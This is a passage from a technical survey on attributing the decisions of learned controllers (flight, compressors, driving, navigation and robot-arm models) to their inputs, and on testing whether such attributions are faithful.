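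The training procedure changed along with the inputs. Controllers with full inputs started each training attempt in a random pose, while those with selected inputs started in one of a few poses that the researchers had chosen to suit the skill. The researchers introduced these poses because they make learning more efficient, so part of the performance in the table may come from the poses instead of the inputs. The study's supplement includes learning curves for selected inputs with random poses, but these show reward during training, not the five performance measures. A clean comparison would train both sets of inputs with both kinds of starting pose and take the same measurements for all four combinations.

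Retraining tests whether a new network can learn the task from certain inputs, while attribution concerns which inputs the original network depended on. Their results can differ when inputs carry overlapping information. For example, the robot computes the position of its feet from its joint angles, so a network trained without the angles can still learn much about them from the foot positions. This may help explain why, in balance recovery, a controller trained on the rejected inputs performed about as well as the others, although training succeeded much less often.

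To find which sensor errors affect the commands most, the researchers also propose multiplying each input's importance by its sensor's noise, as a fraction of the input's range. Local sensitivity is a better measure of importance here than integrated gradients with a zero baseline, which assign no importance to a joint angle of zero even though a small error in that angle can still move the leg.

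### Reading attributions as a control law

An engineer can keep the signs of the attributions in a summary by plotting each attribution against the value of its input. If the points lie on a straight line, the line's slope acts as a gain. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023) uses this approach to study a learned flight controller at TU Delft. The controller flew a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation, a small business jet, and its weights continued to change during flight.

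They chose three manoeuvres in which the aircraft's response is far from linear. In two, the controller had to follow a changing pitch-rate target just above stalling speed. In the third, it had to follow a roll-rate target while the aircraft flew with its nose 13 degrees to one side of its direction of travel. For each manoeuvre, they selected a period when the weights changed by less than 10 per cent of the largest weight, and froze the network at the midpoint. They then computed approximate Shapley values with 200 randomly drawn states as the background.

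For all three manoeuvres, the attributions lay almost exactly on straight lines. To check this result, a linear controller was built from the slopes and applied to the recorded states. It reproduced the real aileron and rudder commands closely, but not the elevator commands. In the faster pitch manoeuvre, its elevator commands had the right shape but mostly the wrong size. In the slower one, they missed an oscillation plainly visible in the real commands.

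De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen attribute the mismatch to the small changes in the weights, which a single frozen network leaves out. When they divided the faster manoeuvre into ten stretches and analysed each separately, the slopes differed between stretches and the reconstructed commands matched much better. They conclude that the controller continuously adjusts a nearly linear law. Conventional autopilots use a related technique called gain scheduling, which switches between linear controllers as flight conditions change. The only clear curvature appeared during stall recovery, at very negative pitch rates and large angles of attack.

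The evidence for near-linearity is stronger for the faster manoeuvre. Each of its stretches lasted roughly 20 seconds and covered about four full cycles, so the straight lines held over the whole range of motion. For the slower manoeuvre, the researchers divided a single cycle into six pieces, so each line only had to fit part of the range, and almost any smooth controller looks linear over a small enough range.

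Keeping the signs lets an engineer compare the control law with flight mechanics. When the nose was rising, the controller moved the elevator to push it down, damping the motion. Its rudder response to yaw rate instead tended to reinforce the turn. The reward did not include yaw rate, which slowly grew in the simulation. The rudder contributions may not have caused this growth, since they were only a few thousandths of a degree. A ranking by importance would have placed them near the bottom and hidden their direction.

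Bezold and colleagues also looked beyond a single ranking when they studied factory air compressors. Their controller used about 4 per cent less energy than the factory's existing one when tested on recorded demand from one representative day. They computed Shapley values for 120 random states, with another 1,024 as the background, and examined nine cases that combined low, normal and high pressure with low, medium and high forecast demand. Low pressure and a high demand forecast increased the compressors' output, while high pressure reduced it. The effect of pressure was strongest at the limits of its range. An operator would want these responses, and the nine cases make them easier to check than an average does.

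The finding that the compressors' own operating levels matter little is less secure. The analysis computed attributions for the sum of all the compressor commands, so any effect that shifted work from one compressor to another cancelled out. The operating levels are the inputs most likely to have such an effect, and separate attributions for each compressor would show whether they do. The network also has a memory of earlier observations, but the analysis covers only the current pressure, forecast and operating levels.

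Bezold and colleagues also followed the attributions over time, sweeping either demand or pressure through a range while holding the other inputs fixed. The forecast's contribution rose and fell with demand, as expected. But in a working factory, higher demand would lower the pressure, which would affect the next command. The sweeps therefore show how the controller responds to its inputs but do not show how those inputs would change in the closed loop.

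In a further comparison, they analysed a controller after only five rounds of training. One compressor's operating level ranked above pressure and the forecast. They treat this as a warning that attributions are meaningful only once a controller has learned something sensible. But the attributions may have correctly described a bad controller, which is what an engineer looking for faults would want.

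### Inputs that never vary

Attributions can be especially misleading for an input that stays constant. Such an input has the same value in every background state, so it cannot receive credit, even if the controller depends heavily on it. In the flight study's roll manoeuvre, the target for the sideways angle was always 13 degrees, and its attribution was exactly zero. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen suggest that the controller had learned to hold the angle without relying on the target, but the zero attribution doesn't show whether it had.

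Gradients have the opposite problem in that they can be large for an input that never changed in training. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a network to guide one aircraft across a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 nautical miles in the middle. At each step the network predicted the future reward for turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right or flying straight, and chose the action with the highest prediction. Its six inputs were the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

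For one sample flight, Mehmeti and colleagues computed the gradient of the highest predicted reward with respect to each input. During the first 140 steps, the gradients were noticeable for inputs describing both the no-fly zone and the target. The gradients for the zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed close to the zone. From step 200 to the end of the flight at step 315, the gradient for the distance to the target dominated. They interpret this as a shift in priorities from safety to reaching the goal.

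The pattern is plausible, but the gradients are weak evidence for it. In the training environment, the zone's centre is always at (20, 20), and only the aircraft's initial heading varies between flights. The zone's coordinates therefore act like extra bias terms. Training adjusts the weights attached to them but provides no examples of how the controller should respond if the zone moves. The network can learn to avoid the middle of the map from the aircraft's position, so its gradients with respect to the zone's coordinates may have nothing to do with how it avoids the zone.

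An engineer could settle the matter by moving the zone, updating its coordinates in the network's input and checking whether the aircraft avoids the new location. If it still flies around the old one, the network has learned a route instead of a rule about no-fly zones. The flight controller needs a similar test with a different target angle. Before interpreting any ranking, an engineer can check how much each input varied in training and in the analysed data.

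### Rare events hidden by averages

An input that is essential in emergencies can look unimportant when its contribution is averaged over all states. Suppose an obstacle sensor supplies 90 per cent of the braking command in 1 per cent of states and nothing in the rest, so its average share is 0.9 per cent. A speed reading that supplies 2 per cent in every state would rank above it, and an engineer looking for sensors to remove might choose the obstacle sensor, even though it prevents collisions.

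The result depends on whether the engineer converts attributions to percentages before or after combining them across moments. Averaging percentages gives every moment equal weight, while adding up the attributions first gives more weight to moments with large commands. If emergencies call for full braking and the command averages 5 per cent of full braking the rest of the time, the obstacle sensor's share of all braking is 15 per cent.

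| Summary | Obstacle sensor | Speed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the shares | 0.9% | 2% |
| Share of all braking | 15% | 2% |
| 95th percentile of the shares | 0% | 2% |
| Largest share | 90% | 2% |

A high percentile may not help. The 95th percentile leaves out the top 5 per cent of states, which includes every emergency in this example. The maximum does reveal the sensor, but a single faulty reading can determine it, and it tends to rise as the recording gets longer.

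The quadruped study ranked the inputs by average and by maximum. The same four types of input led both rankings, but the gravity vector overtook joint angles to take first place in the ranking by maximum. This fits the plots over time, in which gravity matters most during the short period when a fallen robot is rolling over. The agreement is reassuring for these skills, though both rankings use the same baseline and subtract the same average.

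The length of a recording can have a similar effect. Suppose the gravity vector has 60 per cent of the importance during a recovery that takes 1.5 seconds, and 10 per cent while the robot stands still afterwards. Its average share is 35 per cent over a three-second recording but 17.5 per cent over a ten-second one, although the controller and the recovery are the same.

Small samples may miss rare events. Bezold and colleagues computed Shapley values for 120 states. If 1 per cent of states are emergencies, a random sample of that size has a 30 per cent chance of containing none. For events that occur in one state in a thousand, the chance is 89 per cent. It is safer to list the important events beforehand, such as emergency braking or stall recovery, and report each one separately with the number of states it covers. Plots over time can then help find events missing from the list.

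### Explaining an action and explaining an outcome

Even a summary that treats emergencies separately describes only what influenced the controller's commands. An input can strongly influence a command without affecting what happens next. Beechey and colleagues distinguish explaining behaviour (the action the controller takes) from explaining outcomes, such as the total reward it then collects.

In the example of the car that follows road signs, the sign receives credit for the right turn at the first junction. But a left turn would have led to the destination by a route of the same length. Each turn deducts 1 point and arrival adds 10, so the car scores 8 points either way, and the sign contributes nothing to the outcome.

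At the second junction the sign points left, and a right turn would take the car off the map. With the sign, the car collects 9 points from there. If it chose at random, it would collect 9 or −1, an average of 4. If the car uses only the direction on the sign, that direction therefore contributes 5 points. The sign influences the action equally at both junctions, but it affects the result only at the second.

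Beechey and colleagues calculate an input's contribution in a given state by hiding the input only when the controller is in that state. In all other states, the controller receives every input. They then compare the expected reward with and without the input, over every combination of the other inputs. This measures the input's value in that one state. It does not measure the effect of a broken sensor, because a broken sensor's readings would be missing in every state.

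Explaining an outcome takes much more computation than explaining an action. Integrated gradients for an action can be computed from the network alone, but an outcome depends on the whole closed loop, so the engineer has to simulate what happens after each altered action. Even with the quadruped's inputs grouped into nine types, there are 512 combinations of hidden and visible types, and each could need many simulated runs to give a reliable average.

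Beechey and colleagues treat predictions as a third thing to explain. The distance on a road sign may not affect which way a car turns, but it helps predict how long the journey will take. The gradients for the air-traffic network explain a prediction, because they measure how its highest predicted reward changes with each input. A large gradient for any single predicted reward does not show that the input affected the choice of action.

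The engineer also has to specify the outcome, because a measurement can contribute to one outcome and not to another. For example, when a car brakes fully and still hits the vehicle ahead, the measured closing speed is essential to the braking and so contributes to the lower speed of impact. It contributes nothing to whether there is a collision, because the car crashes with or without braking.

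## Attributing the decisions of controllers that use cameras

A single pixel has no fixed meaning, so an engineer has to combine pixel attributions into regions or objects before anyone can use them. The result depends on how the engineer groups the pixels and combines their attributions, as it does with sensor readings.

### From pixels to regions and words

Many recent networks group pixels themselves by dividing the image into square patches and converting each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes as a unit. If the controller also takes written instructions, it converts the words into tokens too. According to *Focusing on What Matters* (2025), an image of 224 by 224 pixels typically becomes 256 tokens, about ten times as many as an instruction.

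Integrated gradients give an attribution for every number in a token. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take images and text as input, adds these up to get one attribution per token, which preserves completeness. It then takes absolute values and reports the image's and the text's shares of the total.

Shares of total absolute attribution favour the image because it has more tokens. Suppose each of 256 image tokens has an absolute attribution of 0.01 and each of 25 word tokens has 0.05. The image receives 67 per cent of the total, although each word token matters five times as much as each image token. The image would receive the same share if its attributions were noise, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, with a signed sum of zero. A report should therefore also give the signed totals and the averages per token.

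Summing integrated gradients within regions gives consistent totals, since moving the boundary between a car and its shadow only transfers some pixels' contributions from one total to the other. Masking, which covers part of an image and records the change in the output, does not add up in this way because it can miss joint effects, just as changing one sensor input at a time can. If a controller brakes whenever it detects at least one of two brake lights, covering either light alone has no effect, but covering both, or the whole car, releases the brake.

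Shapley values have a related difficulty because they switch inputs separately, although neighbouring pixels depend strongly on one another. *Owen-Based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2025) discusses the Owen value, which extends the Shapley value by assigning credit to groups as well as to their members. *Understanding what Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (Goldshmidt, 2025) applies Shapley-based attribution to whole vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs instead of pixels.

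Words also need a baseline, and most language models have no natural one. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* replaces the user's text with padding tokens and the picture with a black image. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to write text from left to right never learn to treat padding or zeros as missing information. The model in that study was instead trained to predict words hidden behind a mask token, so the mask token represents missing information and is a meaningful baseline.

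### Early tests on steering networks

PilotNet, a network built by NVIDIA, steers a car using images from one front-facing camera. It learned from images paired with a human driver's steering, and it outputs the inverse of the turning radius. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) investigates which parts of the image influenced the steering.

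Their method averages the activations in each of the network's five convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. Starting from the last layer, it enlarges the averaged map to the size of the one below and multiplies the two, then repeats this down to the image. The result highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the parked cars along its edge, but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. However, the calculation leaves out the three later layers that turn visual patterns into a steering command, so it could highlight an object that has no effect on steering.

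Bojarski and colleagues tested the highlighted regions by altering the images. They enlarged each region by 30 pixels, shifted the enlarged regions sideways while leaving the background in place, and recorded the steering output. They also shifted only the background, and then the whole image. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the median steering output almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change was proportional to the size of the shift. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

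A sideways shift is a good intervention because the correct response is roughly known, since the steering should follow the lane. The test is less informative about how precise the highlighting is, because the 30-pixel margin includes much of the surrounding image. Shifting randomly placed regions of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from moving so many pixels.

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) used a steering network with built-in attention, a set of weights that scale each part of the image before it reaches the later layers. Adding attention did not make the steering predictions less accurate. The weights form a heat map without extra computation, but a large weight shows only that the information was passed on. For example, the network may attend to a bush where road signs often stand, but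 the later layers may not use that information.

To remove regions that drew attention but had no real effect on the steering, they sampled 500 points according to the attention weights, clustered them into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. On two sets of driving video, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs had no real effect, so more than half of the raw attention map was misleading as an explanation of the steering. The true share may be somewhat lower, because masking one blob at a time also discards regions that can substitute for each other, such as the left and right lane lines.

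### Attributing a driving decision to parts of the scene

When a traffic light overlaps a building in the image, a bright patch in a heat map could refer to either object. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) address this ambiguity in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution* by attributing decisions to named parts of the scene.

The network that Shi and colleagues explain takes a single road image and predicts which of four actions are possible: going forward, braking, turning left or turning right. It was trained on about 20,000 labelled scenes and does not drive a car, so the study contains no closed loop. A second network, the generator BlobGAN, represents each scene as a set of ellipses of up to 40 types. Each ellipse has a position, size, shape and angle, and a list of numbers that describes its appearance. Shi and colleagues named the types by comparing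 them with labelled images, then added directions by hand to give names such as "front car".

The generator turns the ellipses back into an image, and the driving network turns the image into a decision. Both steps have gradients, so an engineer can assign each ellipse a share of the decision. In one scene, the attributions for braking went mainly to cars in three directions. These shares explain the decision for the generated image, so they omit anything the generator leaves out, such as a distant cyclist.

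For heat maps, they also changed the path from the baseline to the input. The Aumann-Shapley formula, which is the same as integrated gradients, uses a straight line. Their version, SIAS, computes a score for every pixel that has not yet reached its actual value:

g = log(1 + s) × |slope|

where s measures how strongly the pixel belongs to an ellipse. At each step the method moves the tenth of the pixels with the lowest scores. This resembles guided integrated gradients, which also change the inputs with small slopes first, but SIAS additionally leaves the core of each object until late.

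The choice of path does not affect the sum of the attributions in theory, but it can change the attributions to individual inputs, even when they are exact. In the braking example, changing the speed first gave all the credit to the gap. This contradicts the claim by Shi and colleagues that the path should not matter in theory and that its effect comes from numerical approximation.

The method's most useful result was exposing a fault in one image, where the attributions linked the decision to go forward to a green reflection on a building. To follow this up, Shi and colleagues added red circles to the validation images, and 27.6 per cent of the decisions were then wrong. The affected ellipses were of the traffic-light type. They conclude that the network relies on colour and shape and makes little use of a light's position. Repeating the test with blue circles would show how much the effect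 depends on colour, and the error rate on unaltered images is needed to interpret the 27.6 per cent. Even so, the experiment measured a weakness that one heat map had only suggested, and that a red sign or a reflection could trigger on the road.

Shi and colleagues' comparison of SIAS with seven other methods also shows how grouping affects a score. They measured how much of each method's attribution fell on the most important scene elements, and counted an element as important if most methods highlighted it. When they used only one element, often a tiny traffic light, the scores were erratic. When they used three, such as car, road and sky, the elements covered nearly the whole image and most methods scored well. They settled on two. SIAS scored best, but because the measure relies on majority agreement, a method gets no credit for finding something the others missed.

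#### Comparison with a straight path

*Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions* (2025), by the same team, makes a more direct comparison with integrated gradients. It covers a camera network with the same four actions and a network that predicts lane changes on German motorways. The lane-change network takes 448 numbers as input, consisting of seven statistics of eight measurements for each of eight vehicles.

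The method computes attributions for an intermediate layer of the network instead of the raw input. It represents the scene by multiplying the activations in the next layer by their gradients, and chooses a path along which this representation approaches its final value fastest. It also finds the baseline by optimisation, lowering the score of the chosen action until the decision changes. For the lane-change network, which has three options, the target score is 0.3, slightly below one third.

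One variant replaces the path with a straight line, which amounts to integrated gradients on the intermediate layer. The table compares the two. Sensitivity-n measures how closely the attributions of groups of features match the change in output when those features are removed. The other two rows give the decision score as features are gradually removed. It should stay high if unimportant features are removed first and fall quickly if important ones are removed first.

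| Measure | Lane change, straight line | Lane change, new path | Camera, straight line | Camera, new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n (higher is better) | 0.608 | 0.685 | 0.722 | 0.822 |
| Least important removed first (higher is better) | 0.808 | 0.889 | 0.762 | 0.835 |
| Most important removed first (lower is better) | 0.171 | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.136 |

The new path did better on every measure, unlike the curved paths that Kavak and Wachinger tested on image classifiers. A curved path guided only by gradients did slightly worse than the straight line. The baseline mattered about as much as the path. Replacing the optimised baseline with zeros reduced sensitivity-n to 0.626 for lane changes and 0.747 for the camera network. Explaining one decision of the camera network takes about 29 seconds, so the method suits investigating recorded decisions.

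### Navigation models that follow instructions

Some newer controllers build on vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text from many sources. A navigation model of this type takes an instruction, such as "go down the hall and stop by the window", and current and past camera images, and outputs movements. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied four such models in simulated buildings in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*: CorrectNav, AwareVLN, DualVLN and NaVILA.

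They applied integrated gradients to the images at 200 decision points. These models generate their output as a sequence of tokens, so the researchers held the generated sequence fixed and explained its average log-probability:

F = (1/n) × Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | inputs)

where y₁ to yₙ are the output tokens. The attributions then measure how much each image token, compared with a corrupted version of it, supported the chosen movement.

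For comparison, they used an intervention score from *Embodied Interpretability* by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of attribution on irrelevant regions predicts how well a robot controller generalises. The score measures how far the planned positions and headings move when groups of image tokens are blurred. Each token's score is the average movement over all the blurred groups that contained it.

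Makowski and colleagues marked by hand the image regions that mattered for each decision. The table gives the fraction of the highest-scoring pixels that fell inside these regions.

| Model | Integrated gradients, top 1% | Integrated gradients, top 50% | Blurring, top 1% | Blurring, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| AwareVLN | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
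| DualVLN | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| NaVILA | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The researchers conclude that the models are about as sensitive to regions a person would call irrelevant as to relevant ones, perhaps because of accidental correlations in the training data. The blurring maps were more concentrated on the marked regions, and they suspect that gradients shrink as they pass back through such large networks.

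These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the image the marked regions cover. A heat map unrelated to the marks would have a score equal to that share at every cut-off. The integrated-gradients score for DualVLN barely changes, from 0.42 for the top 1 per cent of pixels to 0.40 for the top half, which is close to the pattern an uninformative map would produce. A low score could also mean either that the model relies on the wrong things or that the heat map misrepresents a model that relies on the right ones, and measuring agreement with human marks cannot distinguish between the two.

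Makowski and colleagues used only interventions to test the influence of past images and instructions. They blurred a growing share of the stored images, oldest first, and let each model navigate to the end. Blurring half of the images had a modest effect, but blurring 90 per cent reduced CorrectNav's success rate from 56 to 36 per cent and AwareVLN's from 58 to 16 per cent.

At fixed points along the correct route, blurring changed CorrectNav's planned movements substantially and AwareVLN's less, which alone would have suggested the opposite ranking. CorrectNav evidently recovered better from its altered movements. Low sensitivity at each step is therefore poor evidence that a robot can cope with losing an input.

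The response to instructions also varied. Deleting up to five words at a time left the planned movement unchanged in 48 per cent of samples for AwareVLN and 3 per cent for NaVILA. This can be harmless, because the surrounding words may make the deleted ones redundant. The researchers therefore also replaced words with their antonyms, working from the start of the instruction. NaVILA responded strongly to these replacements early in a route and much less later, when the images seemed to determine its movements. The researchers caution that this does not mean NaVILA ignores the later part of an instruction, but anyone who plans to redirect such a robot halfway along a route should test that case.

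### Robot arms with denoising decoders

Vision-language-action models extend the same approach to robot arms. Many of them produce movements by denoising, in which an action decoder starts from random numbers and refines them over many steps into a sequence of actions. An attribution method then has to cover every refinement step, and two runs are comparable only if they start from the same random numbers.

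In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) propose a method for this design and test it on Evo-1, which plans 50 actions in 32 refinement steps, carries out about the first 15 and then takes a new observation. The method multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, keeps the positive results and combines them across layers and refinement steps. It explains the sum of the squared decoder outputs, which measures their size but not their direction.

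Unlike integrated gradients, the method does not produce attributions that sum to a change in the output. It also normalises the scores for image patches and words separately. The maps can therefore show which word mattered most, but not how much the instruction as a whole mattered compared with the image.

For an arm closing a tap, the attributions highlighted the gripper and the tap handle, and the word with the highest attribution changed from "faucet" to "clockwise" as the task progressed. Other cases were less reassuring. At the start of a task with the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", the word with the highest attribution was "bowl", but the most strongly highlighted part of the image was a bottle. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the bottle may have mattered as an obstacle.

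Several maps also highlighted image corners that had nothing to do with the task. The researchers point to a known tendency of networks that process images as patches to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. If this is the cause, a bright patch in a heat map does not necessarily mean that the model used the image content there. They did not test this explanation directly. Masking only the corner patches would be a simple first test.

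Agrawal and colleagues tested the maps by hiding some image patches while the robot acted, choosing the patches again for each new image. They compared GRAF-VLA with random patches and with attention weights from the early layers on two sets of simulated tasks, Meta-World and LIBERO. The table gives success rates.

| Patches hidden or kept | Tasks | Random | Attention only | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
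| Top 10% hidden (lower is better) | Meta-World | 65.8% | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Top 10% hidden (lower is better) | LIBERO | 84.5% | 41.5% | 59.5% |
| Only top 30% kept (higher is better) | Meta-World | 12.6% | 22.8% | 47.8% |
| Only top 30% kept (higher is better) | LIBERO | 4.8% | 56.0% | 37.0% |

Both methods found patches that the robot needed, and neither was consistently better. The comparison somewhat favours GRAF-VLA, because the researchers tuned its settings on each set of tasks using the same kind of masking test, with different random seeds, but did not tune the attention method.

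On Meta-World, hiding the patches chosen by attention changed the planned actions slightly more than hiding those chosen by GRAF-VLA. But when the robot acted on the altered images, hiding GRAF-VLA's patches caused far more failures. Checking only the next planned actions would again have been misleading, because the size of a change in the plan does not show whether it will make the robot fail the task.

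### Whether robots use their instructions

A robot can complete its tasks while making almost no use of its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model without any instructions, and the model succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that received them. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the model could usually infer the task from the image alone. A high success rate on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence that a robot follows instructions.

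*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that when an instruction asks for something unusual in a familiar scene, models tend to ignore it, repeating the behaviour they learned for that scene and picking up objects that were common in training. Its remedy is to run the model with and without the instruction and amplify the difference between the two actions. This can strengthen a weak response to language, but it has no effect if the two actions are identical.

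Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined the internals of two current models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, to find where the instruction affects the action. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks and altered the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general terms ("apple" with "fruit"), reversing directions ("left" to "right"), naming objects that were not in the scene, and deleting the instruction.

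Their main tool was activation patching. The engineer runs the model once with the original instruction and once with the altered one, then repeats the altered run with one layer's activations copied from the original run. The change in the model's error, measured against the demonstrated action, shows how much that layer's response to the instruction matters. Because this needs a separate run for every layer, they first used an approximation called attribution patching:

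effect ≈ (original activations − altered activations) · gradient at the altered activations

This is integrated gradients with a single step, since it multiplies the whole change by the slope at one end of the path. The approximation agreed closely with activation patching for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.95) but was nearly useless for π0.5 (correlation 0.09). At several layers of π0.5, it estimated almost no effect from reversed directions where activation patching showed a strong one. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest saturation as a possible reason. Averaging the gradient over more points along the path might help, but currently only the activation-patching results are reliable for π0.5.

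Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to a missing instruction, so neither ignores language entirely. They reacted much less when the instruction named an absent object. In GR00T N1.7, this change had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the right object. This suggests that a robot asked for something missing from the table might carry on with its usual task instead of stopping.

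Wulff and Cangelosi compared every altered prediction with the original demonstration and did not let the robots act, so their results show that words influence the predicted action but not that the influence is correct. A model that turned the wrong way in response to "left" could produce equally large effects. Both models had also been adjusted to these same ten tasks, in which the layout often reveals the task.

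A simple way to test whether a controller uses its instruction is to keep the scene fixed, change the instruction and let the robot act until the task ends. If the original instruction serves as the baseline, attributions sum to the difference between the two actions and show which words produced it. If the two actions are the same, the sum is zero, and the two runs are enough to show that changing the instruction had no effect at that moment. Engineers should first test instructions to stop or to leave an object alone, because a model that has learned to recognise its task from the image may carry out the task regardless.

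## Testing whether an attribution is right

An attribution can pass the completeness check and look sensible but still misrepresent what the controller depends on. To test it, an engineer needs a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions, within a stated tolerance. By this definition, an attribution may be faithful for one kind of change but not another. For example, it may predict what happens when a sensor fails but not when the car ahead moves a metre closer.

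The weakest common test of an attribution checks only whether it depends on the trained network at all. The strongest changes one thing the controller observes, makes an equally large change elsewhere, and compares the effects.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests for saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much each pixel influenced a network's output. In the first, the engineer replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputes the map each time. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot depend on that learning. In the second, the engineer shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised the shuffled labels. If the new network's map looks the same as the map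 from a network trained on the correct labels, the map contains no information about how images relate to their correct labels.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp boundaries in an image without using a neural network.

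When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network's layers, the integrated gradients attribution for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar, but the signed ranking lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. This happens because integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the difference between the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, random slopes still produce a noisy copy of the picture.

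Sensor readings can have the same problem. Between the empty road and the saturated braking state, the gap changes by 80 metres and the closing speed by 20 metres per second. If a linear controller's two slopes were drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the gap would still receive the larger attribution about 84 per cent of the time. A ranking that untrained networks also tend to produce is therefore weak evidence of what the controller learned in training, and the test should compare signed values as well as absolute ones.

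A method can also fail because of the task. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these pictures. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. Plain gradients pass even though they give zero for both inputs of a saturated brake.

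Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, used weight randomisation to test five methods that alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes. They applied the methods to value-based networks that play the Atari games Ms Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Most of the maps depended clearly on the weights, but those from Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for game-playing agents, changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer. That layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action because it produces the predicted reward for each one.

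The cause was the method's formula, which combines the changes in the predicted rewards for all actions. When Huber and colleagues altered the formula to use only the change for the chosen action, the maps became much more dependent on the output layer. Replacing the method's blurred patches with black ones made little difference.

### Deleting and inserting inputs

A deletion test removes inputs from highest attribution to lowest and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts with all inputs removed and restores the highest-ranked first. Unlike weight randomisation, these tests check whether the highlighted inputs affect the output, but the result depends on what replaces the removed inputs.

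Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests on 1,000 states from each game. They started with a fully altered image, restored about 1.2 per cent of the pixels at a time, and used the area under the resulting curve as the score, with higher scores being better. One of the methods, Occlusion Sensitivity, covers a small square of the image at a time and measures the change in predicted reward. The table gives its scores for Ms Pac-Man with two colours of square, and the scores for maps of random numbers.

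| Map | Missing pixels black | Missing pixels random |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version of the method did well with one kind of missing pixel and worse than a random map with the other. An engineer who ran only one of these tests could have judged either version excellent or useless, depending on the test. The scores also varied widely between states, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 3.5 for the two best results. Black squares have a clear meaning in this game because the background is black and covering an object makes it disappear, but a camera image of a road has no such neutral colour.

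The choice of output also affected which method did best. Huber and colleagues evaluated each map on both the predicted reward for the chosen action and that action's advantage, which is its predicted reward minus the average over all actions. Occlusion Sensitivity did best on the first, and SARFA, a method built to isolate the reasons for choosing one action over others, did best on the second. In Ms Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps that the researchers inspected highlighted the displayed score, while the other methods' maps often did. The maps differed partly because they explained different quantities. The displayed score helps to predict future reward, but a player does not need it to choose a move.

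These tests measure a network's output for one image. For a controller, an engineer can instead hide an input throughout a run and measure how well the machine performs. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues did this for a simulated moon lander and five simulated robots in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They computed approximate Shapley values for 1,000 states per task and averaged the absolute values into one importance score per input. They then replaced one input at a time with its average value and ran the controller for 100 episodes. The table gives the correlation between an input's importance score and the total reward with that input hidden. A value near −1 means hiding inputs with higher scores lowered the reward more.

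| Task | Number of inputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | −0.69 |
| Four-legged ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| One-legged hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

In five of the six tasks, hiding a more important input generally did more damage to performance, though the relationship was loose in the more complex tasks. In the hopper task, hiding any input caused almost the same collapse, regardless of its importance. Across the tasks, when hiding an input of low importance did great damage, the robot had usually fallen over or reached a state that ended the episode. The hopper can fall, unlike the swimmer, and Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that such surprises are more likely in unstable tasks, where a small change in action can cause an irreversible failure.

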